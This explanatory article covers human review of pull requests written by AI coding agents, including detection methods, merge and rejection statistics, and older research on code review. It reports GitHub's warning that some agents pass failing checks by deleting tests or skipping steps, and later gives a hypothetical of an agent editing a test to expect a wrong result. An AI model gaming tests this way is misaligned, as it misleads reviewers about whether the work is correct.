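# Human review of pull requests written by AI agents

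## How a pull request is reviewed, and what an agent changes

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before it joins the project's shared codebase. On GitHub and similar hosting services, the proposal is a pull request (PR), a set of edits with a title and description that stays open for comment until somebody merges or closes it. Teams review partly to catch defects, and partly to improve the code and spread knowledge of it (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). The practice grew out of code inspection, which was more formal and had scheduled meetings and fixed roles. Modern review is lighter, and it assumes a good deal about the author, above all that a person wrote the change and can answer questions about it. That assumption may not hold for the growing share of pull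 requests written by coding agents, which are AI systems that take a task and produce a finished change.

### One small change, from task to merge

Suppose a web shop's search results end with an empty page whenever the number of results is a multiple of twenty. A developer picks up the bug report and starts a branch, a parallel line of work that leaves the shared version unchanged. She finds that the program counts one page too many, corrects the line, and adds a test that checks that a search with forty results produces two pages. She saves the edits as a commit, a recorded step with a short message, and opens a pull request. In the description, she explains what was wrong and why she did not change some similar code elsewhere.

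When a developer opens a pull request, a continuous integration (CI) system automatically builds the program, runs the tests and reports a pass or a failure. The developer or a tool picks a reviewer, who sees the diff, a list of the lines added and removed, rather than the whole program. In many repositories, certain files also have a code owner, who must approve changes to them before a merge.

The reviewer reads the diff and attaches comments to particular lines. He might ask what happens when a search finds nothing. The contributor had not thought of that, so she adds a second test and pushes another commit, and the checks run again. He then approves the change, recording his decision that it may go in, and one of them presses the merge button. Many projects "squash" when merging, which means the hosting service combines all her commits into one. The intermediate steps then drop out of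 the main history, which later causes researchers considerable trouble.

### The same change from an agent

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model that runs in a loop with access to tools until it judges the task complete. The developer gives the agent the bug report, and the agent searches the repository, edits the page count, runs the tests, reads any error messages and tries again. It may also write the commit message and the pull request description. The stages that follow have the same names as before, but a reviewer now learns less from several of them.

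An agent whose pull request arrives with passing tests could run those tests while it worked, and could also edit them. GitHub, which sells both a coding agent and an AI reviewer, warns in its guide *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* that some agents get a failing check to pass by deleting tests or skipping steps. The guide advises reviewers to look at changes to the test configuration before they read any application code. It doesn't say how often agents do this.

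Reviewers also cannot assume that the person who opened the pull request has read it. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. One interviewee described asking authors why they had done something and being told that "AI just did this and I left it like that". In the survey, 24% of respondents said that at least half the time they met authors who could not explain or justify a change. 49% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted authoring, and 26% said less often. These answers are recollections, and people readily complain about colleagues, but the increase is fairly clear.

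A careful description used to be modest evidence that the author had thought about the change, but an agent will write a fluent one whether or not the author has. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents said that descriptions without the needed context had become less common, and only 20% said more common. Yet 42% said that they now spent extra time on poorly explained pull requests more often, against 25% who said less often. Both results could be true if descriptions now contain more detail but no more about why the author wanted the change, though the survey did not test that explanation.

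Agents also change the exchange of comments during review. Some agents read a reviewer's comment and push a revision themselves. In other cases, the author relays messages between the reviewer and the agent. One interviewee described trying to coach an author's agent this way until it was clear that the agent could not do the job. GitHub describes pull requests that get no response after a thorough review, and others where the agent replies but misses the point. The survey results are more positive, with 31% of respondents saying that revisions that failed to address their comments had become less common and 24% saying they had become more common. The interviews leaned towards people with the heaviest review loads, so they probably give a more negative picture.

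How much of the revision a reviewer can see depends on the product. Robbes and colleagues note that revision with OpenAI's Codex tends to happen privately before the pull request appears, while GitHub's Copilot agent opens one early and revises it in public. If a Codex pull request has a single commit and no discussion, its user may therefore have spent an hour correcting the code or not corrected it at all.

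### Three kinds of AI involvement

The phrase "AI-written pull request" covers at least three situations, and studies often pool them.

A developer who uses AI inside her editor may type the fix herself, accept an occasional suggested line, and ask a chat assistant to draft the test. She sees each piece of code as it arrives, and the resulting pull request looks like any other.

She may instead give the whole task to an agent and submit the result under her own name. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes this as the normal route for Anthropic's Claude Code, Codex and most work from the Cursor editor. The paper studied 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories, and 53% of those comments were on pull requests that developers had opened from their own accounts.

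An agent can also have its own account. When someone assigns a bug report to Copilot, Devin or Google's Jules, the agent opens a pull request with a bot listed as the author.

Who is listed as a pull request's author matters to the reviewer. Farrag looked at how often the listed author was an owner, member or collaborator of the repository. This was true for 51% of the comments on Cursor pull requests, 43% for Claude Code, 38% for Codex, 7% for Devin and 1% for Copilot. The reviewer of a Cursor pull request is therefore often talking to a colleague, who may or may not have read the code, while the reviewer of a Copilot one has to find out who asked for it. A study that combines results from these products is partly measuring differences in how their pull requests are submitted.

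Some of the reviewers Newman and colleagues interviewed used to adjust their scrutiny to a pull request author's track record. They found that this stopped working once they could not tell how involved the author had been. One now reads every pull request as if an intern had written it.

### How researchers find agent pull requests

Researchers outside a company can rely only on the traces that agents leave. AI inside an editor leaves almost no traces, and agents proper leave several kinds, all partial.

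Bot accounts are the most reliable sign of an agent. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for signs of agents and checked samples by hand. All 92 account matches they checked in each of two snapshots were genuine. But searching by account can miss most of an agent's commits. In the October 2025 snapshot, searching for Claude Code's account found 28,154 commits. That is 3.3% of the 850,157 they found by also searching for its signature in commit messages, and even the larger figure is a minimum.

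Those signatures are usually a co-author line naming the agent, or a note that a product generated the commit. Users can switch them off, and Robbes and colleagues found instruction files that forbid the agent to sign anything. Codex's command-line version adds no mark by default (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*), and squash merges can remove existing marks. Text matching also produces false positives. When Khosravani and Mockus checked message signature matches by hand, 75% were correct in the October 2025 snapshot and 90.5% in the April 2026 one, and a search by author name returned human developers called Claude.

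Labels on pull requests help mainly where a product adds them by default. In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues found about 2.3 million matches on GitHub for the label "codex" but about 1,900 for the general label "ai-generated".

Researchers disagree about whether a branch name is enough to identify an agent's pull request. Several agents start their branch names with the product's name, such as "codex/", but a person can type the same thing. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, therefore don't count a pull request on its branch name alone. They set aside 38% of 4.56 million candidates, nearly all for this reason. Bodkin and colleagues, who studied the public repositories of prominent AI developers, did count such pull requests and looked for independent confirmation in a sample. They found it for 98% of "copilot/" branches and 95% of "codex/"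 branches, but for only 49% of "cursor/" and 42% of "claude/" branches. The unconfirmed pull requests may still include agents' work, since a person can continue an agent's branch by hand. If those rates hold elsewhere, the strict rule excludes many pull requests that Codex and Copilot did work on.

How active an agent appears depends on whether one counts its pull requests or its commits. AIDev, a public dataset used in many studies of agent pull requests, holds 932,791 of them from December 2024 to July 2025. Khosravani and Mockus compared it with their own count of commits. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 detectable commits, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. The periods do not match exactly, and Claude Code's workflow did not include pull requests until late September 2025, but the gap is far too wide for these differences to explain all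 of it. Codex accounts for 87% of AIDev's pull requests, so an average over the full dataset mostly reflects Codex.

Style might identify an agent's work even when no explicit mark of the agent remains. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five agents, using 41 features such as the form of commit messages and the density of code comments. The classifier identified the right agent with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 97.2%, although it recognised only 57% of the Claude Code cases. The experiment does not yet support the paper's claim that this method can expose undisclosed agent work, because every pull request came from a known agent and none from a human. The results show that the classifier can tell agents such as Codex and Devin apart, which is a different and easier task than telling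 either from a person.

Companies can do better with telemetry, the usage records from the tools. It can even capture suggestions accepted inside an editor, which outsiders cannot see. But it covers only the tools the company has instrumented, and other researchers can rarely check it.

This makes the human comparison group unreliable. Farrag says that his "human" group is strictly the group without detected agent marks, and Ghaleb raises the same doubt about the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human. Bodkin and colleagues compare with early 2024, before the agents they can detect existed, but developers were already using AI in their editors by then. Hidden agent work in the human group will tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are, so a finding of little difference between human and agent pull requests is weaker evidence than it seems.

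### Two checks that share a name

"Human review" can mean a check by the person who directed the agent or by a second person who had no part in the request. The person who directed the agent knows what she asked for and can notice that it solved a different problem, while a second person may notice that she asked for the wrong thing. Bodkin and colleagues cite a figure from Google's chief executive, who said that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", which could mean either kind of review.

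Public data make first-person and second-person checks even harder to tell apart, because GitHub records a pull request's author but not the person who directed the agent. Bodkin and colleagues count a merged pull request as human-reviewed if a human account other than the author's reviewed it within eight weeks. This rule is sensible when people submit under their own names, but it can classify the same check differently when an agent writes the code. Suppose a developer assigns the page-count bug to Copilot, reads the result and approves it alone. The change counts as human-reviewed because the pull request's author is a bot. If another developer gives the same bug to Claude Code, reads every line with the same care, opens the pull request under his own name and merges it, the change counts as unreviewed, even though exactly one person read the code in each case. The study's AI category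 contains both kinds of pull request, so its review rate mixes first-person and second-person checks in unknown proportions.

Farrag tries to separate comments by the person behind a bot's pull request, whom he calls the delegator, from comments by other people. He looks for the delegator among those assigned to the pull request, those who requested a review or received the request, and any account named in a "Requested by" line. This definition is broad. A narrower rule, which excludes people identified only through a review request, removes 29% of the comments he attributes to delegators. His main analyses also exclude comments addressed to the agent by name, reasonably treating "@copilot, rename this" as part of operating the tool. AI may still have written a comment that a second person posted. Of the 996 respondents whom Newman and colleagues asked about their use of AI in review, 13%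 said they sometimes posted AI-generated comments by hand without editing them.

Each project's rules determine whether a director's own approval is enough for a merge. How often does either check happen on an agent's change, how closely do people look, and do they understand what they approve? If they cannot read everything, what can AI reviewers or automatic rules take over and still provide what review was supposed to?

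## What code review achieved when people wrote the code

Judging how well people review agents' changes requires knowing how well they reviewed each other's. Researchers studied this closely between about 2013 and 2018, mostly at Microsoft and Google and in a few open-source projects. They found that review was useful, but that it was less thorough and dealt less with bugs than reviewers expected.

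### From inspection meetings to quick reviews

Formal review goes back to Michael Fagan, who described "code inspection" at IBM in 1976. The author and reviewers sat in one room and looked for defects. The process had six stages (planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up) and could take up to 3% of a project's total effort, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection.

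*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes a consensus that inspections found defects. Inspection meetings were harder to justify. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) cites several studies in which meeting did not help people find more defects, and only one in which it did. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) cites an estimate that scheduling alone wasted 20% of the time an inspection took.

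Most teams kept the second reader but dropped the meeting. Open-source projects had long worked this way. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, by Rigby, German and colleagues, describes experts who reviewed small changes in their own area, each in their own time. In 2013, Peter Rigby and Christian Bird compared such projects with others at AMD and Microsoft. According to Sadowski and colleagues' summary, they found that very different teams had settled on much the same habits. Reviewers looked at small changes before the code joined the shared version. Usually two reviewers worked on a solution with the author instead of just recording the defect. The median time to approval was between 14.7 and 19.8 hours in the AMD, Microsoft and Chrome OS projects. Rigby and Bird suggested that other teams could treat these habits as a model. That is reasonable, but busy teams may also converge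 on habits because they take the least time.

Google's process was even lighter. Sadowski and colleagues, most of them Google employees, analysed about 9 million changes from January 2014 to July 2016. The median change had 24 lines and one reviewer, and its review took less than four hours from start to finish. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of fixes. Most changes drew no comment beyond the approval, so approving an agent's pull request without comment does not by itself show that standards have fallen.

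Google required review of every change, but many open-source projects did not. Beller and colleagues examined more than 30 that said they reviewed code and found only two that consistently reviewed everything. Many well-known projects, including LibreOffice, mostly reviewed code from new developers. An open-source project that merges some agent pull requests without review may therefore be doing what it already did with code written by people.

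### What people wanted from review

Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft employees review code, interviewed them, and then surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. The reasons people gave fall into four broad groups: finding defects, improving the code in other ways, spreading knowledge, and sharing responsibility for the code. Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of managers and 44% of programmers. Among programmers, code improvement followed closely at 39%, while only 8% put knowledge transfer first and 6% shared ownership. (Some people evidently gave more than one first choice, since the figures for all the options add up to more than 100%.)

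Google had different priorities. One of its first employees, who introduced review there, told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. Catching bugs was welcome but secondary. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) argues instead that defect detection is the central purpose and that the other benefits often fail to match what practitioners urgently need. It relies partly on the same Microsoft survey, which is good evidence of what people hoped review would achieve but not of what it did achieve.

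### Finding defects

Reviewers find bugs, but mostly small ones. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from 200 discussions in Microsoft's review tool, and only 78 of them (14%) concerned defects. Of those, 65 were about logic, typically a wrong condition or a case the author hadn't considered, such as the search that finds nothing in the web shop example. Only five comments were about security, close to the roughly 1% that *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports for review comments in general. Another Microsoft study, by Czerwonka and colleagues, concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs". *The End of Code Review* explains that they meant deep errors of logic. When Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 Google engineers about a recent change, only two said that the reviewers' comments had found a bug.

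According to Bacchelli and Bird, this is because reviewers usually don't understand the change well enough to find anything deeper. Programmers in their survey said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Of those surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. Some interviewees admitted that in code they didn't know, they looked only for obvious bugs. Reviewers often asked the author about what they didn't understand, which only works if the author knows the answer. In 20% to 40% of cases, they went to talk in person.

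Review may do more for correctness than these low rates suggest. The Microsoft sample contained only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out every case in which a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it without replying. Even a low rate can also amount to many bugs. Google's developers made about 20,000 changes each working day, so if reviewers found a bug in 2 out of 44, they caught about 900 a day, though two answers are far too few to establish such a rate. Comments also don't record the mistakes that authors avoided because they knew a colleague would read the code.

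The most direct evidence linking review to later defects comes from McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*. They studied four releases of three open-source systems (Qt, VTK and ITK) and counted the defects fixed in each component in the six months after release. They tested whether components with less review had more defects, after allowing for size, complexity, recent changes, earlier defects and the number of authors.

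Components with lower review coverage, meaning that people had reviewed a smaller share of the changes, tended to have more defects, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. Participation, or how involved reviewers were in the changes they reviewed, also mattered. In the models' estimates, low coverage could mean up to two extra defects in a component, and low participation up to five. These are the largest estimates, not typical ones, but they suggest that a team gains little by sending every change to a reviewer who barely looks at it.

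The study was observational, however, so it cannot establish the paper's claim that poorly reviewed code "has a negative impact" on quality. Teams that neglect review of a component may also neglect its tests. Review coverage also had little room to vary in Qt and ITK, where more than 95% of changes had a review. McIntosh's *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices* examines the same three projects again and finds that reviewers' expertise is also significantly linked to quality, which is consistent with what Microsoft's programmers said about familiar files.

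### Improving the code

Code improvement is the purpose of review with the clearest evidence, because researchers can see it happen. It accounted for 29% of the comments in Bacchelli and Bird's sample, more than any other category. In these comments, reviewers asked authors to follow better practices, delete unused code or make the code more readable.

Beller and colleagues compared each version of the code that an author submitted for review with the next one, because review comments don't show what authors did in response. They did this for the two projects that reviewed everything, and sorted more than 1,400 differences by hand. About 75% of the differences made the code easier to understand or maintain without affecting what the program did, and 25% changed its behaviour. Edits to code comments made up 20% of the total, and better names 10%. An earlier study of university and industrial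 software found the same 75:25 split. Reviewers of agent pull requests who mostly ask for clearer names and tidier structure are therefore asking for the kind of change that made up most of the differences in both studies.

Between 7% and 35% of the review comments led to no change, and 10% to 22% of the changes were made without a written comment. The number of changes also did not depend on who the reviewer was. This is surprising, given how much expertise seems to matter elsewhere, but a corrected spelling and a prevented crash each count as one change.

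These studies did not measure how much the improvements were worth. One senior developer at Microsoft had seen many reviews in which someone commented on formatting but missed a security problem. Several of his colleagues thought reviewers made such comments because they were easy. Google leaves much of this work to automatic checkers so that reviewers can concentrate on whether the code is understandable. Newman and colleagues' respondents report a similar shift in their own attention since AI tools arrived.

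The Microsoft, Google and open-source studies support one another well, but they are not fully independent because Alberto Bacchelli co-wrote all three.

### Spreading knowledge

All but one of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees brought up learning as a reason for review without being asked about it. Authors learned from comments, and reviewers learned from reading the code. Only 12 of the 570 comments pointed an author to something to learn from, but that count is a poor measure of learning because it leaves out what reviewers learned by reading.

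Rigby and Bird tried to measure this learning by comparing the number of files a developer had changed with the number she had changed or reviewed. Reviewing raised the total by 66% to 150%, depending on the project. Sadowski and colleagues repeated the comparison at Google and also found that developers had seen clearly more files than they had edited. This is good evidence that review exposes people to code they would not otherwise see. It does not show whether they understood the code, as a reviewer can approve a change to a file and remember nothing about it a week later.

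At Google, developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as their more experienced colleagues. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that reviewers need to ask fewer questions as they get to know the code, and that developers learn from reviews over time. That may be so, but reviewers may also stop commenting on the work of people they have come to trust.

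### Sharing responsibility

There is little evidence on this purpose besides what people say. Managers at Microsoft wanted more than one person to know each part of the code, in case the expert left, and they didn't want anybody to be able to make changes "secretly". Some developers copied a whole team into their reviews so that everyone would know what was coming. One developer with more than 30 years in the industry said that regular review had made people less protective of their code. Beller and colleagues mention a leading Eclipse developer who publicly admitted that he "feels scared" when he commits code without a review.

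These remarks suggest that a second person's approval makes authors feel less alone in taking the risk. None of the studies tested whether teams handle failures better as a result, or whether reviewers feel responsible for what they approve.

### Large changes

Reviewers find large changes hard to review well. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the number of useful comments fell as changes grew. Google strongly encourages its developers to keep changes small. Its developers waited a median of under an hour for initial feedback on small changes and about five hours on very large ones.

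At Google, the average number of comments rose with the size of the change, up to a peak of 12.5 for changes of about 1,250 lines. Beller and colleagues likewise found that code authors made more changes during review when the task involved more files and more altered lines. Large changes therefore got more attention in total, but the peak at Google was still only about one comment per 100 lines, and even very large changes there had fewer than two reviewers on average.

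Some large changes need less attention per line. If a developer uses a tool to rename something in 300 files, a reviewer can check the renaming rule and a few examples. Google exempts large deletions and automated restructuring from its advice to keep changes small. A new 1,000-line feature needs closer review, whether a person or an agent wrote it, because each part may contain its own mistake.

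### How many hours a tripled output needs

Sadowski and colleagues tracked Google developers' activity for five weeks in late 2016. The median time spent reviewing was 2.6 hours a week, and the median number of changes reviewed was four a week. This gives a rough estimate of 39 minutes per change, or about 37 lines an hour at 24 lines per change.

People surely read faster than 37 lines an hour. Dividing one median by another is crude, and the average change was probably much longer than 24 lines. The time also includes writing comments and checking revised versions. It is better to treat the figure as a slow estimate for the whole job of reviewing, and to try a much faster one as well.

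In this example, ten developers each write three changes a week, which was the median at Google. The team produces six changes a day, or 144 lines, and each change has one reviewer. Agents then triple the team's output, while the changes stay the same size. Review hours are the number of lines divided by the review rate, so the slow estimate before the increase is 144 ÷ 37, or 3.9 hours a day. The last column assumes that reviewers work five times as fast.

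| | Changes a day | Lines a day | Hours of review a day at 37 lines an hour | Hours of review a day at 185 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 144 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| After | 18 | 432 | 11.7 | 2.3 |

Even at the slow rate, the team could manage this if everyone took an equal share. Each developer would spend just under six hours a week on review, up from about two. Developers on open-source projects reported spending 6.4 hours a week on review well before agents existed, and the median respondent in Newman and colleagues' 2026 survey reported 6 to 10 hours.

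Review work is seldom shared equally. If only two of the ten know the code well enough to approve changes, each of them goes from about two hours of reviewing a day to nearly six, even before any queue builds up. The estimate also assumes that an agent's change takes no longer to review than a colleague's. Google's 39 minutes came from reviews in which the author had usually written the code and could explain why it was there. A reviewer who has to work that out alone will need more time or will understand less.

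## Acceptance: what a merge, a revision or a rejection shows

Most research on agent pull requests measures their outcomes, because GitHub records whether somebody merged each one, a person or a bot closed it without merging, or it is still open. The merge rate is the share of closed pull requests that were merged. A rejection is any closure without a merge, whatever the reason. A revision is any change to the code after a pull request is opened and before it is merged.

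None of these definitions involves the quality of the code, yet people cite merge rates as if they measured the quality of the agent's work.

### Merge rates

Li, Zhang and Hassan introduced the AIDev dataset in 2025. Their early analysis covered 7,122 pull requests from repositories with more than 500 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). According to *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026), Li and colleagues found that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, particularly for new features and bug fixes. One developer submitted 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, compared with 176 without one over three years.

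*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 33,596 agent pull requests in a larger version of the dataset, which covers repositories with more than 100 stars. Projects had merged 71.5% of them, and the rate varied widely between agents.

| Agent | Pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |
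| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |

Codex accounts for about two-thirds of the sample. Without it, the merged share falls to 51%. Acceptance also varied by task, with projects merging 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements.

These shares count open pull requests as unmerged. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that 21.6% of the same 33,596 pull requests had closed without a merge and 6.9% were still open. Excluding the open ones, the merge rate is about 77%.

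Whether 77% is high depends on how often projects merge pull requests that people write themselves. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the best-controlled comparison. It matches 567 pull requests from early 2025 that carry Claude Code's signature, drawn from 157 projects, with 567 unsigned ones by the same developers in the same projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the signed pull requests and 91.0% of the unsigned ones. Because the same people submitted both, differences in reputation cannot explain much of the gap. The match is imperfect, though, since some of the unsigned pull requests were up to ten months older.

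Popescu and colleagues found a different result in a broader sample of about 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. Claude Code and Codex had a higher share of their pull requests merged than people did, while Copilot and Devin had a lower share. The sample included repositories with no stars, which accounted for about 75% of Codex's pull requests and 40.5% of people's. Many of these repositories are presumably personal projects in which developers merge their own agents' work. The median merged Codex pull request was open for half a minute. Its user may have read the code beforehand, but hardly anyone can have reviewed it on GitHub in that time.

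### From "merged" to "good"

The popular argument is that projects merge agents' changes at a high rate, so the changes must be good. For this to follow, four things have to be true:

1. Projects merge a large share of the changes that agents produce.
2. The tasks that agents get are a fair sample of the work people care about.
3. Somebody examines each change before merging it.
4. People who examine a change accept it if it is good and refuse it if it is bad.

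Merge rates don't establish even the first of these, because they leave out attempts that developers discard before opening a pull request. As Popescu and colleagues point out, Copilot can open a draft pull request on its own, while Codex does so only after a person approves. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and get 50 right. One agent opens a pull request for every attempt, and reviewers merge the 50 good ones, for a merge rate of 50%. The other agent's users check the results first and discard 40 of the 50 bad ones, so they open 60 pull requests. Reviewers again merge the 50 good ones, and the merge rate is 83%, even though the agents are equally good. GitHub has no record of the discarded attempts, so nobody can correct the published rates for them.

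The choice of tasks can raise the merge rate in the same way. If a team gives its agent only spelling corrections and version updates and keeps the difficult bugs for people, a merge rate of 95% mostly means that the team knows what to delegate. Developers seem to be selective. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample of merged pull requests, 18.8% of those from Claude Code involved tests, against 4.5% of the others, and documentation and restructuring were also more common in those from Claude Code. But broad differences in task don't explain why Codex did so much better than Copilot in Ehsani and colleagues' data. Codex had a higher merge rate in every category with more than a handful of cases, including bug fixes (82% against 42%), although the bugs it was given could still have been easier.

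Reviewers also probably don't examine every change. Suppose an agent, instead of fixing the web shop's page count, edits the test to expect the wrong number of pages. The checks pass, and a busy colleague merges the change without opening the diff. GitHub records the same merge as it would if he had reviewed the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

Some researchers have looked at what happened before the merge for signs that someone examined the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* In 79%, they found no revision in response to feedback and no commit by a reviewer. This could mean that the code needed no changes or that nobody checked whether it did.

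Nachuma and Zibran modelled whether projects merged or closed each pull request. Having at least one review was the factor most strongly correlated with a merge, even after they controlled for the agent and the size of the change. They call this an association. Reviewers may choose pull requests that already look promising. Adding tests made no significant difference to the odds of a merge, which is odd if reviewers are mainly judging whether the code works.

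*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) predicted the outcome without analysing what the code does. Its models used facts available when a pull request opens, such as the length of its description, the number of changed lines, the time of day and the repository's stars. The best models had F1 scores above 0.95, but this is weak evidence that the code hardly matters. If 77% of closed pull requests end in a merge, a rule that always predicts a merge already has an F1 score of 0.87. A repository's exact star and fork counts may also allow a model to identify the repository and learn how often it merges pull requests. Short, clear changes may also be better on average.

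### What maintainers accept when they do read the code

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether careful readers can tell good changes from bad ones. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent writes a fix for each problem, and an automated grader runs tests to check whether the fix works. METR wanted to know how many of the fixes that pass would also satisfy the projects' maintainers.

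METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, who together covered 95 of the problems. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. For the main analysis, METR used only fixes that had passed the grader and assumed maintainers would refuse the rest. The maintainers worked in GitHub and decided whether to accept each change or ask for more work. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, and did not tell them which pull requests came from an AI.

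As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their own projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. The refusals seem to have been mostly over details, since the maintainers rated the average human fix as about 90% of the way to being ready. A single merge or refusal is therefore weak evidence about a change, even when an experienced maintainer has read it properly.

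METR adjusted the agents' results by dividing the share of an agent's fixes that maintainers accepted by 68%, the share of human fixes they accepted. If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's fixes, for example, METR would report 0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 50%, meaning the agent's fixes were accepted half as often as the human ones. The grader's scores needed no adjustment because every human fix passed its tests.

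After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests.

The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were as strict about the human fixes as about the agents'. It also rests on a small control group, in which maintainers accepted 32 of 47 human fixes. A standard 95% interval for the true human rate runs from about 54% to 80%, so the 50% in the example could be anything from 43% to 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The main result still holds, because even if the true human rate were only 54%, METR's averages would imply a gap of about 15 points.

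The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. They rejected others because the code passed the tests but broke something else or did not solve the problem at all. A careful reader can evidently find faults that a project would let in if it merged whatever passed its automated tests.

METR says its result does not establish a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work in response to comments. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and some may have recognised the human fixes. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. Newer models may well do better, and METR found only weak evidence on whether the gap was growing.

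### Why projects reject agents' changes

Inferring bad code from a rejection is just as risky. Suppose three colleagues each give the page-count bug to an agent, and all three agents fix it correctly. If the team merges one pull request and closes the other two as duplicates, the merge rate is 33%.

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests, 562 of which were still accessible, and assigned each a main reason for rejection.

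| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human interaction before closure | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed build or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect code | 19 |
| Incomplete code | 15 |
| Other | 35 |

Only 34 of the 562 pull requests were closed mainly because a reviewer pointed out that the code was wrong or incomplete. Adding those with failed builds or tests brings the number with a fault in the code to 133, or 24%.

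The largest group of rejected pull requests is the hardest to interpret. Ehsani and colleagues describe them as abandoned by reviewers, and at one point say that this explains a majority of failures, although the share is 41%. Some reviewers may have read the code, disliked it and closed the pull request without comment. In other cases, the person who asked for the change may have lost interest, or a bot may have closed the pull request after a period of inactivity. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that Devin automatically withdraws its own inactive pull requests. A good fix can be rejected because nobody has time to review it, so these rejections will increase when reviewers have less time, even if the agents' work stays the same.

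*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejections to problems with the agent's provider, such as Copilot reaching its request limit. Some of these pull requests had no commits, so there was no code to judge.

Peralta and colleagues tested whether merges and rejections reflect what agents can do. After excluding pull requests that only bots had reviewed, they had 9,799 closed pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars, and they inspected 353 rejections. They classed 126 (35.7%) as agent failures, meaning that tests failed or a reviewer said the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity. The remaining 117 (33.1%) left no usable evidence.

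Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejections substantially overstate agents' errors. This is broadly right, since at least 31% of the rejections had some other cause. But agent failures could account for anywhere between 36% and 69% of rejections, depending on why the unexplained third were rejected. Among rejections with a known cause, the share was 53%. They also count duplicates as a workflow problem, which is generous to the agents, because the agent or the person directing it could have checked for existing work before requesting a review.

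The reasons for rejection varied by agent. Failures by the agent made up 48% of Codex's rejections in the sample but only 24% of Devin's, so rejection rates are a poor way to compare the two.

Studies differ widely on the share of rejections that have no explanation. Watanabe and colleagues found no stated reason for 64% of the rejections they examined, and *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* reports 68%. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), which covers only bug fixes, reports 4%. The samples differ, and the researchers probably also differed in how willing they were to infer a reason from circumstances such as a failed test or a later pull request. Watanabe and colleagues' two coders reached only moderate agreement on the reasons before they discussed their differences.

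According to Farrag, Hindi and colleagues (2026) found that functional failures were the main problem among rejected pull requests with review comments. They also found that most rejected pull requests had no inline comment. These findings seem to contradict the other studies, but they fit if reviewers comment mainly when there is something in the code to discuss. Hindi and colleagues also used a language model to sort the cases, so their categories may not match those of people who sorted by hand.

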